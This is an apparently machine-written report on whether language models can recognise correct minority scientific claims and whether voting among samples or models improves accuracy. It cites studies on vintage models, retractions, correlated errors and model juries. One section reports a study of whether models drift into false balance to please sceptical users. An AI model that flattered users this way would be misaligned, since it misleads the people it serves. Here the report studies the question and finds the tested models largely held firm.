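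The hundred documents from the start of this report, 70 giving answer A and 30 giving answer B, show how both sides could be partly right. Suppose each model learns the share of each answer exactly but writes at a temperature of 0.5, which favours the more common answer. The table gives the share of B in the corpus as the process repeats.

| What the next model trains on | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
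|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's text | 15.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| All earlier text, plus 100 new model-written documents each round | 22.8% | 14.5% | 6.1% |
| Half model-written text, half fresh human text | 22.8% | 17.6% | 17.0% |

Keeping the old text slows the loss of B without stopping it. Adding fresh human text stops the loss, but leaves B well below its original 30%. If the models wrote at a temperature of 1, the expected share would stay at 30% in every row, so the result depends heavily on how strongly they favour common answers. B's share would fall in the same way whether B was a rare mistake or the correct answer, so the process could make the corpus either more or less accurate. The last row assumes that people keep giving B 30% of the time, which may not hold if they start getting their answers from the models.

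## Can a model recognise a claim that is right but held by a minority?

Erasing rare answers usually removes more errors than truths, because most people who reject an expert consensus are wrong. A model that always sided with the majority of experts would nearly always give good answers, though in 1984 it would have blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. To avoid that mistake without making many new ones, a model has to distinguish the few correct dissenters from the rest very reliably.

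### Why deferring to experts usually wins

Suppose that on each of 1,000 questions most experts agree and a minority dissents, and that the minority is right on 50. (The 5% is only an illustration, since the true figure surely varies by field.) A model that always follows the majority gets 950 right.

A second model examines the evidence in each dispute. It accepts 80% of the correct dissents (40) and 10% of the incorrect ones (95). As a result, it gets 895 questions right, 55 fewer than the model that never examined the evidence. The table shows how this result changes if it accepts fewer incorrect dissents.

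| Incorrect dissents accepted | Share of accepted dissents that are right | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 895 |
| 4.2% | 50% | 950 |
| 2% | 68% | 971 |

In general, let *b* be the fraction of dissents that are right, *h* the share of correct dissents that the model accepts, and *f* the share of incorrect ones. Judging beats deferring only when

*h*/*f* > (1 − *b*)/*b*.

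If only 5% of dissents are right (*b* = 5%), the model must be more than 19 times as likely to accept a correct dissent as an incorrect one for most of the dissents it accepts to be right. If half of all dissents were right, any ability to tell them apart would be enough. The case for deferring to the consensus is therefore strongest where the consensus has survived many tests, and weaker where experts have little evidence.

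### When the experts are wrong

Trusting experts corrects a popular myth like the one about shaving, but it makes a false answer more likely when most experts share the error. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart, and most geologists wrongly rejected the idea for decades. According to Scientific American, the greatest problem was that there was no direct evidence that continents move and no known mechanism that could supply the immense energy required. Wegener also got a good deal wrong. For example, he thought that individual continents moved, when in fact whole plates of the Earth's crust do. Most geologists did not accept the movement until the 1960s, after studies of magnetism in old rocks and of the ocean floor had produced evidence that was unavailable when Wegener died in 1930.

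A model trained on the geology of 1930 should therefore have given continental drift a modest probability. It should also have separated whether the continents had moved from what had moved them, two questions that people at the time often argued about together. Wegener was right about the first and wrong about the second.

Marshall and Warren had stronger evidence from the start. In 1984 they reported in *The Lancet* that almost all their patients with ulcers had the bacteria. This didn't prove that the bacteria caused the ulcers, because an ulcer might have made infection easier. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. In later trials, ulcers were much less likely to return once antibiotics had cleared the infection. In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

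Expert opinion changed within about ten years, but a count of documents changes more slowly. Suppose doctors had published 100 papers a year for 30 years blaming acid and stress, then from 1994 published 100 a year blaming the bacterium. The two groups of papers wouldn't be equal in number until 2024. A model that weighted all those papers equally would lag far behind the experts who wrote them.

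### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

Goldman, whose guru and followers appeared earlier, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Besides counting the independent experts on each side, Goldman's paper suggests four tests:

- **Arguments.** A novice may not be able to follow the technical reasoning, but can notice whether one expert keeps answering the other's objections and the other doesn't. The risk is that this rewards skill in debate.
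- **Credentials.** Degrees, posts and other specialists' appraisals are evidence of competence.
- **Interests.** An expert who gains from one answer deserves less trust when giving it.
- **Track record.** Some expert predictions are easy for outsiders to check. A novice can't calculate the date of an eclipse but can look up on the day.

These tests would have given mixed results on ulcers in 1984. Credentials favoured the majority, since Marshall had still been in training when the work began. Interests counted somewhat against the majority, because companies made large profits from drugs that reduce stomach acid, although Marshall and Warren, then unknown, also had reputations to gain. On track record, the standard theory correctly predicted that acid-reducing drugs would heal ulcers, but the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking them. An infection could explain the relapses,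 and even a layperson could see that this favoured Marshall and Warren's argument.

Most of this information is available in text, so a language model could in principle apply all four tests. It also has an advantage over Goldman's novice because it can read the technical papers. But it is hard to tell whether a model is weighing the evidence, because if its training data covers the history of medicine, it can simply repeat which side turned out to be right.

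### A theory test with the names removed

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an attempt to separate judgement from memory. The researchers gave an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters two explanations of the same observations and asked which was the *reinterpretation*, the one that revises existing concepts. Three of the five cases came from history, including that of quasicrystals, whose atoms form an orderly pattern that never repeats. Dan Shechtman reported them in 1984, but Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, wrongly insisted that they were ordinary crystals grown together in a pattern known as twinning.

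The researchers constructed the other two cases themselves. The model saw three versions of each case: one with the real names, one with every name replaced, and one with every name replaced and without the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. It answered each version twelve times, and guessing would score 50%.

| Case | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
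|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinning | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that the model behaved on these cases as if it were recalling the answer. The relativity case seems to support this, because its algebra is recognisable even when the symbols are renamed. Excluding the relativity case, the model scored only 35% with names replaced.

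However, the constructed cases are harder to explain by recall, because they have no history and the model still did far better on them with the original names. Names may help partly by making clear what each quantity is, so replacing them may make a problem harder to understand as well as harder to recognise. A score of 25% is also well below what guessing would give, which suggests that the model was following a misleading cue.

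The test is also very small, with only five questions. The researchers calculate a probability of about five in a billion that guessing would match the score with real names, but this treats twelve answers to the same question as independent evidence. Their direct comparison of real and replaced names gives a much weaker *p*-value of 0.03. Spotting a reinterpretation also isn't quite the same as judging which theory the evidence supports. The result is a good reason to distrust any test that uses famous episodes under their own names, but it provides little evidence about what larger models can do with an unfamiliar dispute.

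### Models that have read only old text

Another way to rule out hindsight is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. These *vintage* models learn from text in which the majority view was wrong about many things, and researchers don't have to disguise the questions.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present Talkie-1930, a language model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They then tested how well it predicted the text of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its predictions were worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. They also gave it examples of programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked it to write new ones. It managed some one-line programs and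 small edits, once turning an encoding program into a decoding one by changing a plus sign to a minus. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie's answers expressed doubt that there would be a second world war and described 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

GPT-1900 is smaller, with 3.29 billion parameters, and was trained on text written before 1900. The developer mhla reports in *GPT-1905* that a sibling model of the same size, trained on about 40 billion tokens, learned about Max Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of electrons but not about special relativity. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a third model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens and asked all three about historical events from before each model's cutoff. The strict standard required the right year and some accurate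 detail that wasn't in the question, while a looser one required only the detail.

| Model, after instruction training | Parameters | Cutoff | Strictly correct | Correct by the looser standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% |

These models have so little knowledge of their own period that they may fail to judge a scientific dispute simply because they lack the evidence. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent earlier periods, the instruction-trained Talkie scored 22.6, while the modern Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Part of the problem is that software has to transcribe old pages from scans. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training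 on human ones, although simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

Later knowledge also leaks into the training data. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and knew some details of the Second World War. Luo and colleagues found that models correctly described at most 0.9% of events after their cutoffs, even by the looser standard. But a model that recalls only a third of the events it should know probably won't reveal much of what has leaked either. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, including one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library catalogues that date every volume of a long-running series by the year the series began. Scientific journals are often long-running series, so such leaks could easily reveal how a scientific dispute ended.

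### Discovering a theory and recognising one

Levine and colleagues mention that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. Their own tests don't cover theories that were in dispute at the cutoff. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends experiments like Hassabis's, in which a system receives only the earlier observations and some consistency requirements. It argues that failure would also be informative, particularly if the same system could find simple laws in artificial worlds.

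Others expect models to fail. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that language models don't make the kind of leap Planck made in 1900, when a result that classical physics couldn't explain forced him to propose a physical possibility outside that theory. It cites a related argument by Zahavy, who traces Einstein's insight to imagining the experience of falling, which a model trained on text has never had. The claim that models can't make such leaps looks weaker now that AI systems have proved long-open mathematical conjectures, but a computer can check each step of a proof, which often isn't possible for an argument in physics.

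Recognising a correct minority claim should be easier than coming up with one, because somebody has already written it down. Wegener's theory of continental drift, for example, was in print in 1930. The model only has to treat it as more likely to be true than its number of supporters would suggest.

A good test would need minority claims that were wrong as well as ones that were right. If researchers asked Talkie only about continental drift and other ideas that were later accepted, a model that always sided with the minority would get a perfect score. They would also have to include claims such as Percival Lowell's, that intelligent Martians had dug canals, and check that the model rejected them. They could then give it the evidence available in 1930 and see whether its confidence moved in the right direction.

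### A corpus that put the Earth at the centre

The nearest thing to such a test uses astronomy from before Copernicus. In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) trained a small model of 110 million parameters on 2,851 books from Project Gutenberg, using filters to remove passages about modern astronomy. De Bernardis then trained a copy further, mostly on astronomy from that earlier period, such as Aristotle and Ptolemy. Both models completed 1,680 passages, including "When Mars, Jupiter, or Saturn seem to reverse their course for a time", and Claude Haiku 4.5 classified the results.

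| | Before the old astronomy | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the Earth moving | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Clearly favours an Earth-centred universe | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| No clear position | 41% | 54% |

Training on the old astronomers therefore made the model vaguer without making it more committed to their view. It did sometimes write that the Earth moves, once in a confused passage about the seasons. De Bernardis attributes such statements to the model recombining what it had learned, if the filters worked. But Aristotle and Ptolemy both discuss a moving Earth in order to reject it, so the idea was not new to ancient astronomy, and a keyword filter might not catch every trace of it. In any case, about 94% of the output was only partly coherent, so the results can't show whether a better model would recognise that the evidence favoured Copernicus.

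De Bernardis also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger model that already knew modern astronomy, on the old texts. It then wrote more often about celestial spheres and epicycles, the small circles that Ptolemy added to planetary orbits. But among passages in this older style, the share taking each position stayed fairly stable. The training seems to have changed which kind of writer the model imitated more than the beliefs it gave that kind of writer, much as the persona account would predict.

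### Reading the state of opinion in a live dispute

While a dispute is still open, researchers can't test whether a model picks the right side, but they can test whether it describes the disagreement accurately. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) chose high-temperature superconductors as their test case. These materials conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures the standard theory can't explain. The researchers started with about 180,000 papers on superconductivity and kept the most-cited tenth from each year. GPT-5 mini then scored each abstract from 0 to 5 for how strongly it supported each of nine possible mechanisms.

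About 5,400 papers supported at least one mechanism, and on average each supported 1.8. Three mechanisms dominated: the standard theory's, in which vibrations of the crystal pair up the electrons, one based on magnetic fluctuations, and one based on strong repulsion between electrons. The balance differed between families of material and shifted after each major discovery, so a single overall percentage would have hidden most of the disagreement.

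The results changed little when the researchers reworded the prompt or raised the temperature, and more when they switched models. These checks show that the method is stable, but several related models could misread a paper in the same way.

Cheng and colleagues also tried to correct for the popularity of methods. They weighted each paper by its citations and by how new its techniques were, so that a technique introduced 20 years ago counted 37% as much as a new one. For pure elements such as lead, this moved support away from the standard theory, which is well established there. They read this as a possible sign of emerging ideas, but it may be an artefact of the weights. Multiplying by citations also brings frequency back in, since a paper with 1,000 citations counts a hundred times as much as one with ten, even if many of those citations are critical. Cheng and colleagues warn that neither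 frequency nor citations determine the truth.

Finding the consensus on a single narrow claim can be harder. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 718 claims with a position recorded in expert-run databases, such as whether one protein activates another. On 406 of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the experts about 55% of the time with no documents, 60.3% when it read one relevant abstract, and 52.2% when it read five abstracts found by a search. It tended to treat a lack of support in the abstracts as evidence against the claim. A system that kept searching and stored the evidence in an organised record reached about 80%. So a model that reports "the consensus" after a quick search may be reporting only what the search returned.

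### When a user voices doubt

A model that agreed with every doubter would be useless for identifying correct dissent. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested whether models retreat from well-established science when a user sounds sceptical. Cheon collected 135,000 responses about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and looked for *false balance*, in which a response presents a settled finding and its rejection as equally credible.

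None of the models retreated in this way. On climate, Llama used nearly three times as many phrases asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical, and a separate judge rated its answer to the sceptic as more assertive in 63.6% of pairs. Qwen asserted the consensus somewhat more but softened its tone, while Mistral hardly changed. Cheon then tested whether a simple classifier could detect the user's scepticism from each model's internal activations. It did so perfectly for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral, whose answers may have stayed much the same because its activations barely reflected the user's doubt.

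This firmness didn't hold for every subject or in longer conversations. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker when the user was sceptical. Over five increasingly hostile turns about climate, its statements of basic facts weakened while its corrections of myths grew stronger.

The consensus is right on all three subjects, so a model should stand firm. But the sceptical prompts added doubt without good evidence, so a model can pass this test by always repeating the majority view. Such a model would resist Marshall just as firmly. A more demanding test would compare users who merely express doubt with users who present a sound new result, and check that only the second group changes the model's answer.

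### Findings that science has withdrawn

Retraction is a simpler case in which a rare document should outweigh many common ones. A journal may retract a paper with a one-page notice after other articles have cited the paper for years. The notice doesn't prove that the finding is false, but it withdraws the paper as evidence.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. GPT-OSS 120B identified 18% as retracted, Gemma 3 27B identified 16% and DeepSeek R1 identified 12%. All three missed the same 125 articles. They often replied that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, so they may have been checking the supplied text instead of trying to recall the retraction notice. When the models were given valid articles in full, about one in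 900 usable answers wrongly called the article retracted.

Thelwall also asked the models whether published articles contained clear errors in their methods. The models reported such errors in 58% to almost 100% of articles, depending on the model and journal. Thelwall checked a few of these claims by hand and found that some were wrong and others were trivial. A model that reports errors in nearly every study can't use them to pick out the bad ones, which is a serious weakness if we want it to overrule a consensus based on the evidence.

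Removing a withdrawn claim from a trained model is difficult too. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote two sets of questions, in different formats, about 141 claims from retracted papers. They trained OLMo 3 to stop giving the old answers to the first set. Afterwards it gave them 45% of the time on that set, down from 88%, but still 78% of the time on the second, down from 85%. The model had mostly lost particular wordings and kept the claims. Another method suppressed the old answers to both sets in Llama 3, but the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 65% to 51%.

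### Report the balance or judge the evidence?

One view is that an assistant should report what experts think and how far they agree. The base rates support this, and so does the finding that Thelwall's models couldn't tell serious errors from trivial ones. A mistaken verdict from a widely used assistant would also reach millions of people at once, far more than one mistaken doctor would mislead.

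The other view is that an assistant should weigh the evidence itself, because reporting expert opinion passes on every error that experts share. Reporting could also help preserve those errors if researchers repeat an assistant's answers in papers that later models learn from. It also requires judgement, because somebody has to decide who counts as an expert, which papers to include and whether to count ten papers from one laboratory separately.

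The stronger case at present is for a model to report expert opinion by default, and to depart from it where something outside the model, such as a calculation or a public dataset, can check the result. That would leave many disputes in medicine and history to the experts. But a minority claim can be worth testing even when the model defers to experts about what to believe. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a dissenter is right, a decisive trial would cost $1 million, and a correct new treatment would be worth $100 million. The trial is worth $5 million on average, so it should go ahead even though the dissenter is probably wrong.

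An assistant can therefore be useful without deciding which side is right, provided it separates how widely a view is held from how strong the evidence for it is. A good answer about ulcers in 1984 would have been that most doctors blamed acid and stress, that two doctors in Perth had found bacteria in almost all their ulcer patients, and that a trial of antibiotics could show who was right.

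## Does agreement among many answers or many models bring us closer to the truth?

If a model can't identify the correct side of a dispute, a developer might try taking a vote. The developer can ask the same model many times and return its most common answer, a method called *self-consistency*, or ask several models once each. Condorcet's theorem gives a reason to expect either vote to help, provided the voters make different mistakes. But all of one model's answers come from the same parameters, and different models are trained on much of the same text, so the voters may make the same mistakes.

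### Asking one model many times

Repeated sampling can only reveal which answer a model already favours. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, a popular wrong answer 60% of the time and various other answers the rest of the time. A theorem in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) limits the chance that the right answer wins a vote among *N* replies to at most

e^(−*N*(√0.6 − √0.3)²),

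which is about 0.6% for 100 replies. A single reply would have been right 30% of the time. Like lowering the temperature, voting reinforces whichever answer is already in the lead.

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) measured how often this matters in medicine. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, each exam question eight times and looked at the questions on which all eight answers agreed.

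| Question set | Questions with unanimous answers | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

On ordinary questions, unanimity is still good evidence that an answer is right. When the eight answers disagreed, the system retrieved documents and tried again. On MedQA, 58.2% of the answers it settled on in the fourth round were wrong. But the votes alone can't show which unanimous answers are wrong. Error rates also depend on the model. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model of the same size, was wrong on 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers, and much larger models would probably do better still.

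### Asking several models

A second model helps only if it fails on different questions or in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they looked at the questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, pairs picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

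Models from the same company had more similar errors, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared company and architecture. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a vote among them may catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain.

Shared training data can't explain all of this agreement. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people who had never read the same books would often choose the same wrong one. Accurate models are also marked wrong mostly on the hardest questions and on questions whose official answer is mistaken. In the second case, the models may agree because they are right.

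Developers also use language models as judges to choose the better of two responses. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) created ten judges by prompting each of five open models in two styles. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges by the effective-number formula. Hossain and colleagues then compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of responses.

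| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five open models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

(Ties count as wrong, which lowers the first score in particular.)

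GPT, Claude and Grok, though made by three different companies, made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They still scored highest on this test because each was so accurate, but voting added only about one percentage point to their average accuracy. On a second set of pairs, about safety, their average accuracy was 71%, and voting lowered it to 68.0%. The mixed panel did best on that set, with 71.3%.

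Counting correlated votes as separate evidence can also make a difference between two AI systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs from one category of questions and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one side. In 28% of these samples, the preference was significant when each vote counted as one observation but not when each pair did.

### Fifteen models and Colombian law

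In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without web access. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%. The researchers conclude that majority voting doesn't help.

That conclusion depends on what the vote is compared with. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, almost ten points below the vote. The vote lost to Gemini partly because it gave the weakest model, which scored 57.7%, the same weight as the others. A user who doesn't know which model is best might reasonably prefer the vote, but anyone who has marked a few hundred answers can identify the best model and use it.

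Manrique and colleagues also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. But each question had four options, so 15 random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The figure is therefore poor evidence that the models know more than their vote shows.

### When agreement beats trained verifiers

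Voting looks much better in *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and the paper compared several methods for choosing the right one. Self-consistency chose the most common of the 12 answers. Four verifiers, which are models trained to score solutions, read each solution in full. The "jury" was Qwen, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each solved the problem once without seeing the 12 solutions, and the answer most of them gave determined the choice.

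| Method | AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | MATH-500 (500 problems) | GPQA (198 science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 36.7% | 95.2% | 33.3% |
| Best of the four trained verifiers | 56.7% | 95.6% | 32.3% |
| Jury | 56.7% | 96.6% | 35.9% |
| Perfect choice among the 12 | 56.7% | 98.6% | 53.0% |

The jury made the best possible choice on every AIME problem, but it beat self-consistency by only six problems. On MATH-500 it clearly beat three of the verifiers, but its lead over the strongest one could be due to chance. The GPQA scores are surprisingly low for models this strong, which suggests that something in the test lowered the scores, so the mathematics results deserve more weight.

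More samples from one model did not make up the difference. When the jury could give its own answer instead of choosing among Qwen's, it solved 70.0% of the AIME problems with one attempt per model, while a vote among 32 attempts by a single model solved 43.3%. Across the tests, errors were more strongly correlated between attempts by one model (0.68) than between models from different companies (0.47).

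Liu also derives a law that predicts how well a jury will do from three measurements: its members' average accuracy *a*, the correlation of their errors *ρ*, and the *shared-misconception rate* *s*, which is how often a model that is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer. The law treats each question as having its own difficulty, drawn from a distribution whose spread depends on *ρ*. Its most useful result is the probability that all *M* members agree on the same wrong answer:

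floor = *s*^*M* × the product of ((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*)/(*k* + *j*) for *j* = 0 to *M* − 1, where *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1.

The product is the probability that every member is wrong, and *s*^*M* is the probability that they then all give the same wrong answer. Suppose four models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 0.16% of questions. With a correlation of 0.3, all four are wrong on 3.3%. At that correlation, they all give the same wrong answer on 2.1% of questions if *s* is 0.9, and on 0.03% if *s* is 0.3.

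A version of the law that allows for several popular wrong answers predicted the jury's accuracy on seven tests with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. The largest error was on AIME 2025, where it predicted 53.1% and the jury scored 43.3%. *a*, *ρ* and *s* have to be measured on questions with known answers, so the law can't be used to detect a misconception shared by the people who wrote the answer key.

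### Why voting works in some tests and fails in others

Much of the difference comes from how wrong answers are spread. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so two models that make mistakes at different steps will rarely arrive at the same wrong number. Liu's jury never unanimously gave a wrong answer on either AIME test. Its unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA. Some of the shared errors came from conventions that every model applied, such as giving a quantity in the unit textbooks normally use.

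On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, all members of the jury gave the same wrong answer to 14.3% of questions. Liu attributes this to the format, which offers up to ten options per question. But more options should make accidental agreement rarer, so shared beliefs or mistakes in the answer key seem more likely causes.

Two other papers tie the value of agreement to whether answers can be checked. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) tested votes on factual knowledge, common sense, expert-level questions and forecasts, and found that the wisdom of crowds does not carry over to language models. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* reports that polling can work for mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked, but usually fails elsewhere. Yet Liu's jury succeeded in mathematics without checking any solutions. The more direct explanation is that models have rarely read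 the same calculation error many times, whereas they may well have read the same false belief about history or medicine that often.

The relative accuracy of the models also matters. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) analysed 767,520 answers to multiple-choice questions and a separate digital forensics test, and found that pooling votes equally helps when models are about equally good and complement one another. In the forensics test, one of the two most accurate models was far ahead of the other, and pooling helped only when the weaker one had between a twelfth and a sixth of the vote. Liu also accepts that a group of very unequal models won't beat its best member, which is what happened with Colombian law.

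Errors can cancel in another way when the answers are numbers, because one model may guess too high and another too low. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, cites an experiment in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, but the experiment had only 31 questions and could easily have missed a real difference. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three small models from different companies made more accurate estimates and forecasts after discussing them than when researchers simply combined the models' separate answers. These results conflict with the failure on forecasts in *Consensus is Not Verification*, so it remains unsettled whether models form wise crowds of forecasters.

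### Can a correct minority win?

Discussion might let a model with the right answer persuade the others, but it can also pressure that model into switching to a wrong one. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models the answers of seven other participants who all agreed on a false answer. The models switched to the false answer 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when they reasoned first. In classic experiments with people, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, an ally with the same group label as the majority made no difference.

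In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the minority answer should replace the majority's. Three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions separately and then debated each one for two rounds. They ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of those (25.5%), so always siding with the minority would be a mistake. For most reversals to produce a right answer, a method has to be about three times as likely to reverse a vote when the minority is right as when it isn't. When only 5% of dissenters are right, it has to be 19 times as likely, which is far harder to achieve.

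The researchers trained a set of decision trees on 22 features of each debate, such as whether the minority kept its position and whether it introduced new arguments. Of the majority-vote reversals that changed whether the final answer was right, 81.2% corrected a wrong answer. A language model that read the debates and picked a winner lowered accuracy overall, perhaps because it shared the majority's blind spots. But the decision trees also relied partly on a language model, since GPT-4o supplied eight of the features. The researchers also set the threshold for reversing votes separately for each set of questions, choosing whichever gave the largest gain, so the result may be overstated.

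When all of a model's answers agree, there is no minority answer to consider, so Wang and colleagues looked for opposing evidence instead. They had the model write search queries for evidence that might contradict its answer, retrieved documents and asked the question eight more times. Across the three main medical tests, the majority answer changed on 14.0–26.5% of the questions the model had got wrong, but on only 3.3–5.5% of those it had got right. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without giving it any documents changed none of the 746 unanimous answers on MedQA, so the content of the documents mattered.

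Right answers are much more common than wrong ones, though. With a neutral prompt on MedQA, the documents overturned 12 of the 100 wrong answers (12.0%) and about 23 of the 646 right ones (3.6%), so a system that adopted the new answers would do worse. The test is more useful for deciding when to decline to answer. By combining it with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another, Wang and colleagues could answer 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%, down from 13.4%.

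### The answer that is more popular than expected

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way for a crowd to overrule its own majority. Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg, and also know that many people get this wrong. The *surprisingly popular* method uses that second piece of knowledge, as in this simplified version of the example from the paper:

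1. Everyone answers the question. Two-thirds (67%) say yes and one-third (33%) say no.
2. Everyone predicts how many people will say yes. Those who said yes predict 86%, and those who said no predict 71%. The average prediction is 81%.
3. The organiser compares the votes with the predictions. Yes received 67% when people expected 81%, and no received 33% when they expected 19%. No did better than expected, so the method chooses no.

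A second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, shows why confidence can't replace predictions of how others will vote. The correct answer is yes. In the simplified version, the votes again split 67% to 33%, and each side is as confident as before. But people now expect only 42% to say yes, so yes is the surprisingly popular answer. Someone who saw only the votes and confidence levels couldn't tell the two questions apart.

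Across 490 questions put to people, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split. Prelec and colleagues caution that the method can't work if the available evidence is misleading. It also assumes that people have a realistic idea of how others would vote if each answer were true. Most doctors in 1984 might have expected no votes for a bacterial cause of ulcers. Marshall and Warren's two votes would then have made that answer surprisingly popular, but two votes for a mistaken theory could have had the same effect.

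With language models, the surprisingly popular method has done slightly worse than majority voting. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, four models judged 871 items of code review, and the method was about one percentage point less accurate than majority voting. Several variants of a related method, the Bayesian truth serum, also lost accuracy, although they gave better estimates of how likely an answer was to be right. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the surprisingly popular method did worse than majority voting in a simulation of four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. On questions with four options, it scored 90.5% and majority voting scored 92.6%. This version of the method uses the whole set of answers to calculate how often one model's answer occurs together with another's, instead of asking for predictions.

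In their simplest example of this failure, two models are always right, two others guess, and each question has two possible answers. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. The two good models always agree, so the method gives their votes less weight because each is easy to predict from the other. The guessers agree only by chance, which makes their agreement surprising, so the method chooses their answer. A predictable vote among people may reflect a shallow belief that everybody shares, but good models may be predictable simply because they are usually right.

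Ai and colleagues did better by giving more accurate models more weight. Under their assumptions, the best weight for a model with accuracy *x* on questions with *K* options is

*w* = ln((*K* − 1)*x*/(1 − *x*)).

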